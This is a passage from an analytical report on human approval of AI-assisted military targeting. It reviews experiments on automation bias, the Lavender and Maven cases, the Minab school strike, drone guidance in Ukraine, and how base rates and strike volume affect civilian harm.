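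The Defence Fund's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), make eligibility subject to "developments in international law", so a new treaty ban could narrow what the fund supports without an amendment. But the fund ends on 31 December 2027, halfway through the 2027–2028 mandate that the November 2026 conference gave the expert group in Geneva. A protocol agreed there could affect EU spending in this way only if the next fund contains a similar rule.

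## Evidence on human approval, machine error and civilian harm

European funding conditions, the Geneva drafts and the policies of most European governments rely on people rejecting a target when the software is wrong. Experiments and the records of the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine help show whether people actually do this.

An officer who approves a target controls the attack only if the officer would have decided differently had the target been wrong. Two biases can prevent this. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject it even when the machine is more reliable than they are.

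Human decisions and machine errors have both contributed to deaths. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces these accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

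### Civilians and unreliable advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

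Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, people least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. If they are right, an army that gives its officers only a short introduction to AI might make overreliance worse.

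However, a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Many participants also had good reason to accept help, since on average they had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is hardly better than guessing. The survey is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how many errors result.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants play drone operators advised by a robot. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them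 it could make mistakes. Its advice was random, so following it could not improve anyone's judgement.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41%, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's humanlike manner explains little of this, since even a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box changed participants' minds 65% of the time.

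Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble military target identification. Participants were unsure what they had seen, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though they had no evidence of its accuracy. An officer would be in a similar position if the drone video was too poor to check a marker and nobody had told them the software's error rate.

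### Soldiers and cadets

People with military training do better in some of the newer studies. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

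The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain these results, but they did not test this directly. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment accounts for that difference, but it can't rule out the effects of others, such as the three years between the surveys.

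These figures count only cases where a cadet changed their answer. If a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept the answer, the study did not count it as automation bias, although in a real command post it would also end in a wrong strike. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The number of trials is close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right.

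In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

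This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But it compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and does not show how often soldiers notice that a target is wrong. An officer might be slightly more sceptical of software than of analysts and still approve most of the wrong targets from either. Explanations made participants as willing to trust the software as the analysts, but this is not clearly an improvement. More trust helps only if the software is right, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some explanations increased misplaced trust.

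In other situations soldiers may ignore the software. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films that simulated the view from the camera of a remote-controlled gun. In each film a person carrying an item such as a rifle, a camera or a phone approached or walked past friendly soldiers, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had AI-style labels that identified the objects correctly or incorrectly. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. An experiment this small could miss a small effect, but the result differs markedly from that of Holbrook and colleagues. The cadets could see what the person was holding, whereas the players in the drone game had to rely on memory.

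Advice can also influence how people weigh civilian lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose between options that sacrificed different numbers of soldiers and civilians. When their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 48% changed their choice. The share was almost the same for both kinds of adviser. Of the 30 cadets who changed, 28 changed again when they received the opposite advice. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. Still, software that recommends how much civilian harm to accept may affect an officer's judgement as much as a colleague would.

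Working with software can also make people feel less responsible. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets who played drone operators reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when they worked with an AI. Feeling less responsible could make operators less careful, though it does not change their legal responsibility.

### What the experiments leave out

In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants gave their own answer before they received the machine's. This order is a safeguard because it makes people look at the evidence first. An officer using targeting software usually sees the software's marker first and then looks for a reason to doubt it, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a real command post. Armies could copy the experiment and hide the software's answer until officers have entered their own, but this would take longer and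 would not work if the software also selects which images the officers see.

The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than an army would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If one marker in 180 is wrong, as in the earlier example of the drone searching for howitzers, an officer may approve 179 correct markers before a wrong one appears. More accurate software would then make fewer errors, but officers would be more likely to miss each one.

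Such experiments mostly test whether people act on bad advice. They provide little evidence about omissions, such as when the software fails to mark a clinic and the officer therefore never looks for it. They also can't reproduce months of fatigue, anger at an enemy or pressure from a superior who wants more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army can create excessive trust by instructing staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. A sceptical officer has little effect if the software's score is sufficient under the rules.

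### Lavender in Gaza

The dispute about Lavender centres on such instructions. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said the army had approved general use of the lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% had links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army had allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

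The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It added that officers assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm separately for each strike. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, likewise states that only a commander in the Israeli army can make the final decision to use force.

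In both accounts, a person approved the targets, but the accounts differ on what that person did before approving them. Checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks' work, at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Logs of the approvals would largely settle the disagreement, but the army has not published any.

Kahn and colleagues doubt the account that checks took only seconds. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and think the results more likely reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the approving officers may have followed their rules carefully, and longer checks would have changed little. By contrast, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls Lavender the best-documented example of rubber-stamping. That claim is too strong because the evidence is mainly anonymous testimony,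 although several officers gave similar accounts and had little obvious reason to invent them.

Both accounts cast doubt on human approval as a safeguard for civilians. If the checks were hasty, the officers had too little time to find mistakes. If commanders knowingly accepted weak evidence and many civilian deaths, humans fully controlled the policy, but their control did not protect civilians.

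### A thousand targets a day

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, wrote in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement and describes an earlier demonstration in which a 20-person army team with Maven did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003.

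At 1,000 targets a day, one person approving them all would have about 86 seconds for each, working 24 hours a day without a break. If each target needed a 30-minute review, the reviews would take 500 hours a day. About 21 people would have to be reviewing targets at any moment, which would require 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If a second person independently checked every target, the army would need 125 people.

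The US military could easily spare the 125 people needed to verify targets for 1,000 strikes a day, so the article in Responsible Statecraft is arithmetically wrong to claim that humans cannot verify that many. The staffing requirement is more worrying for an army that uses software to cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20. It would have too few people on duty for half-hour reviews at this pace, even if they did nothing else. Campaigners' proposals for minimum review times would therefore limit how far an army could cut its targeting staff.

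The figure can't show how carefully US forces checked their targets in Iran, because armies prepare many targets months or years before a war. An analyst may have spent days on a missile site that aircraft hit on the first morning. For such targets, an outdated review is a greater danger than a hasty one.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds, killing at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to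 believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Accounts of the software's role differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, since US procedures require it, but he was giving an opinion, not evidence from the investigation.

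The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore doesn't know whether Maven found the site by analysing images or passed on an old entry from a database. It also doesn't know whether the screen showed the age of the images, how long anybody looked at them, or whether the officer who approved the strike had any other source.

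The cause of the error, and therefore the remedy, depends on these details. If Maven passed on an old entry, the same mistake could have happened without AI. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because American intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav military office at the wrong address, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. The remedy for this kind of mistake is to put an expiry date on information and check the site again before the strike. If Maven misread an image, engineers would have to test and correct the software. If officers treated its recommendation as confirmation that somebody had recently checked the site, the cause was automation bias, and the remedy is to change training, staffing and screen design.

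According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the US regional command responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. Software that compares each target with recent images and lists of schools could find outdated entries faster than analysts can. But it would not replace the analysts' work if the images are old, and officers might check even less if they know that a second program has already approved the target.

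In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The case is a serious warning for European governments because NATO now uses its own version of Maven. However, an error rate can't be calculated from a single strike, and the total number of wrong strikes is unknown. A disaster like Minab could have happened even if 999 of the first day's 1,000 targets had been correct.

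### Better aim in Ukraine

Supporters of automation argue that it can also spare civilians. The best evidence from Ukraine concerns drones that steer themselves through the last part of their flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, mainly by keeping them on course despite jamming.

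At a hit rate of 10–20%, four to nine drones miss for every one that hits, while at 70–80%, fewer than one misses for every two that hit. Each drone that misses may explode somewhere else, so better guidance should reduce accidental harm near houses. An attack drone usually carries much less explosive than a 155 mm artillery shell, which can kill people about 50 metres away. If a drone with good guidance replaces a dozen shells aimed at a howitzer near a village, the villagers are probably safer.

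Bondar's figures are broad ranges and do not come from a controlled trial. More importantly, a hit rate measures whether the drone reaches its chosen target, so a strike on a tractor would count as a success if the pilot or the software had marked the tractor as a howitzer. The Ukrainian ministry's figure of 70% for Avengers does not show how often such mistakes occur, because it leaves out false alarms.

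The war also provides evidence that accurate weapons do not protect civilians from an attacker who wants to hit them. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Most of these drones had a camera that let a human pilot see the target. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The pilots chased people on bicycles and in ambulances while exercising the close human control that many treaty supporters ask for.

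Autonomous drones would not necessarily do less harm, because an attacker who is willing to target civilians can program software to do so. But comparing machines with careful soldiers leaves out many of the people who fight wars. A fair test would compare the software with the decisions the same army makes without it, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has published the data needed to do this.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

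Even accurate software can misidentify most of the people it flags if the people it looks for are rare. Suppose an army scans the data of 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1%, or 1,000, are fighters. The software correctly flags 95% of the fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 950 fighters, but also 5% of the other 99,000 people, which is 4,950. Of the 5,900 people flagged, only about 16% are fighters.

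When the software is "95% accurate", 95% of the people on its list are fighters only if about half of the people scanned are fighters, as the table shows for 100,000 people. A general who hears the accuracy figure could easily mistake it for the share of fighters on the list.

| Share of fighters | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
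| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The same software may therefore work well near a trench in an area civilians left long ago and very badly in a crowded city. Test results from one place are little help in predicting what share of the people it flags elsewhere will be fighters, even if its error rates are the same. This matters for European armies that want to use Ukrainian battlefield data, because most vehicles near the Ukrainian front are military, while most on a Lithuanian road are civilian.

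A second check can help a great deal when it uses independent information. If an analyst who is also right 95% of the time reviewed all 5,900 people this way, about 900 fighters and 250 others would remain, so 78% of the list would be fighters. An analyst who sees only the data that the software used is likely to make the same mistakes. If the analyst approves everything, the share stays at 16%.

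If 90% of Lavender's 37,000 names were correct, as reported, 3,700 were wrong. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so if Lavender scored nearly all of them, it wrongly flagged only about one civilian in 600, compared with one in 20 for the software in the example. Lavender may have been that much more accurate. But the army may also have started with a much smaller group of suspects, or the people who checked the sample may have counted weak links to Hamas as membership. The 90% can't be interpreted without knowing which of these is true. In any case, a link to Hamas does not by itself make somebody a lawful target.

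### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

Even if software reduces the number of civilians who die in an average strike, total civilian deaths can rise if the army attacks more often. Shereshevsky regards this as a more serious danger than automation bias, and illustrates it with a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. The AI system would produce 18,250 targets a year, about 180 times as many. If the army attacked them all, total civilian deaths would be about nine times as high even if the software had reduced deaths per strike by 95%.

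Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument. An army also needs aircraft, ammunition and a reason to attack, so it will rarely strike everything on its list. A faster attack might shorten a war and save lives. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find.

Researchers can't calculate whether automated targeting has killed more civilians than it has spared, because armies seldom disclose whether software helped to choose a particular target. The calculation would require figures for the number of strikes and civilian deaths in comparable campaigns with and without the software.
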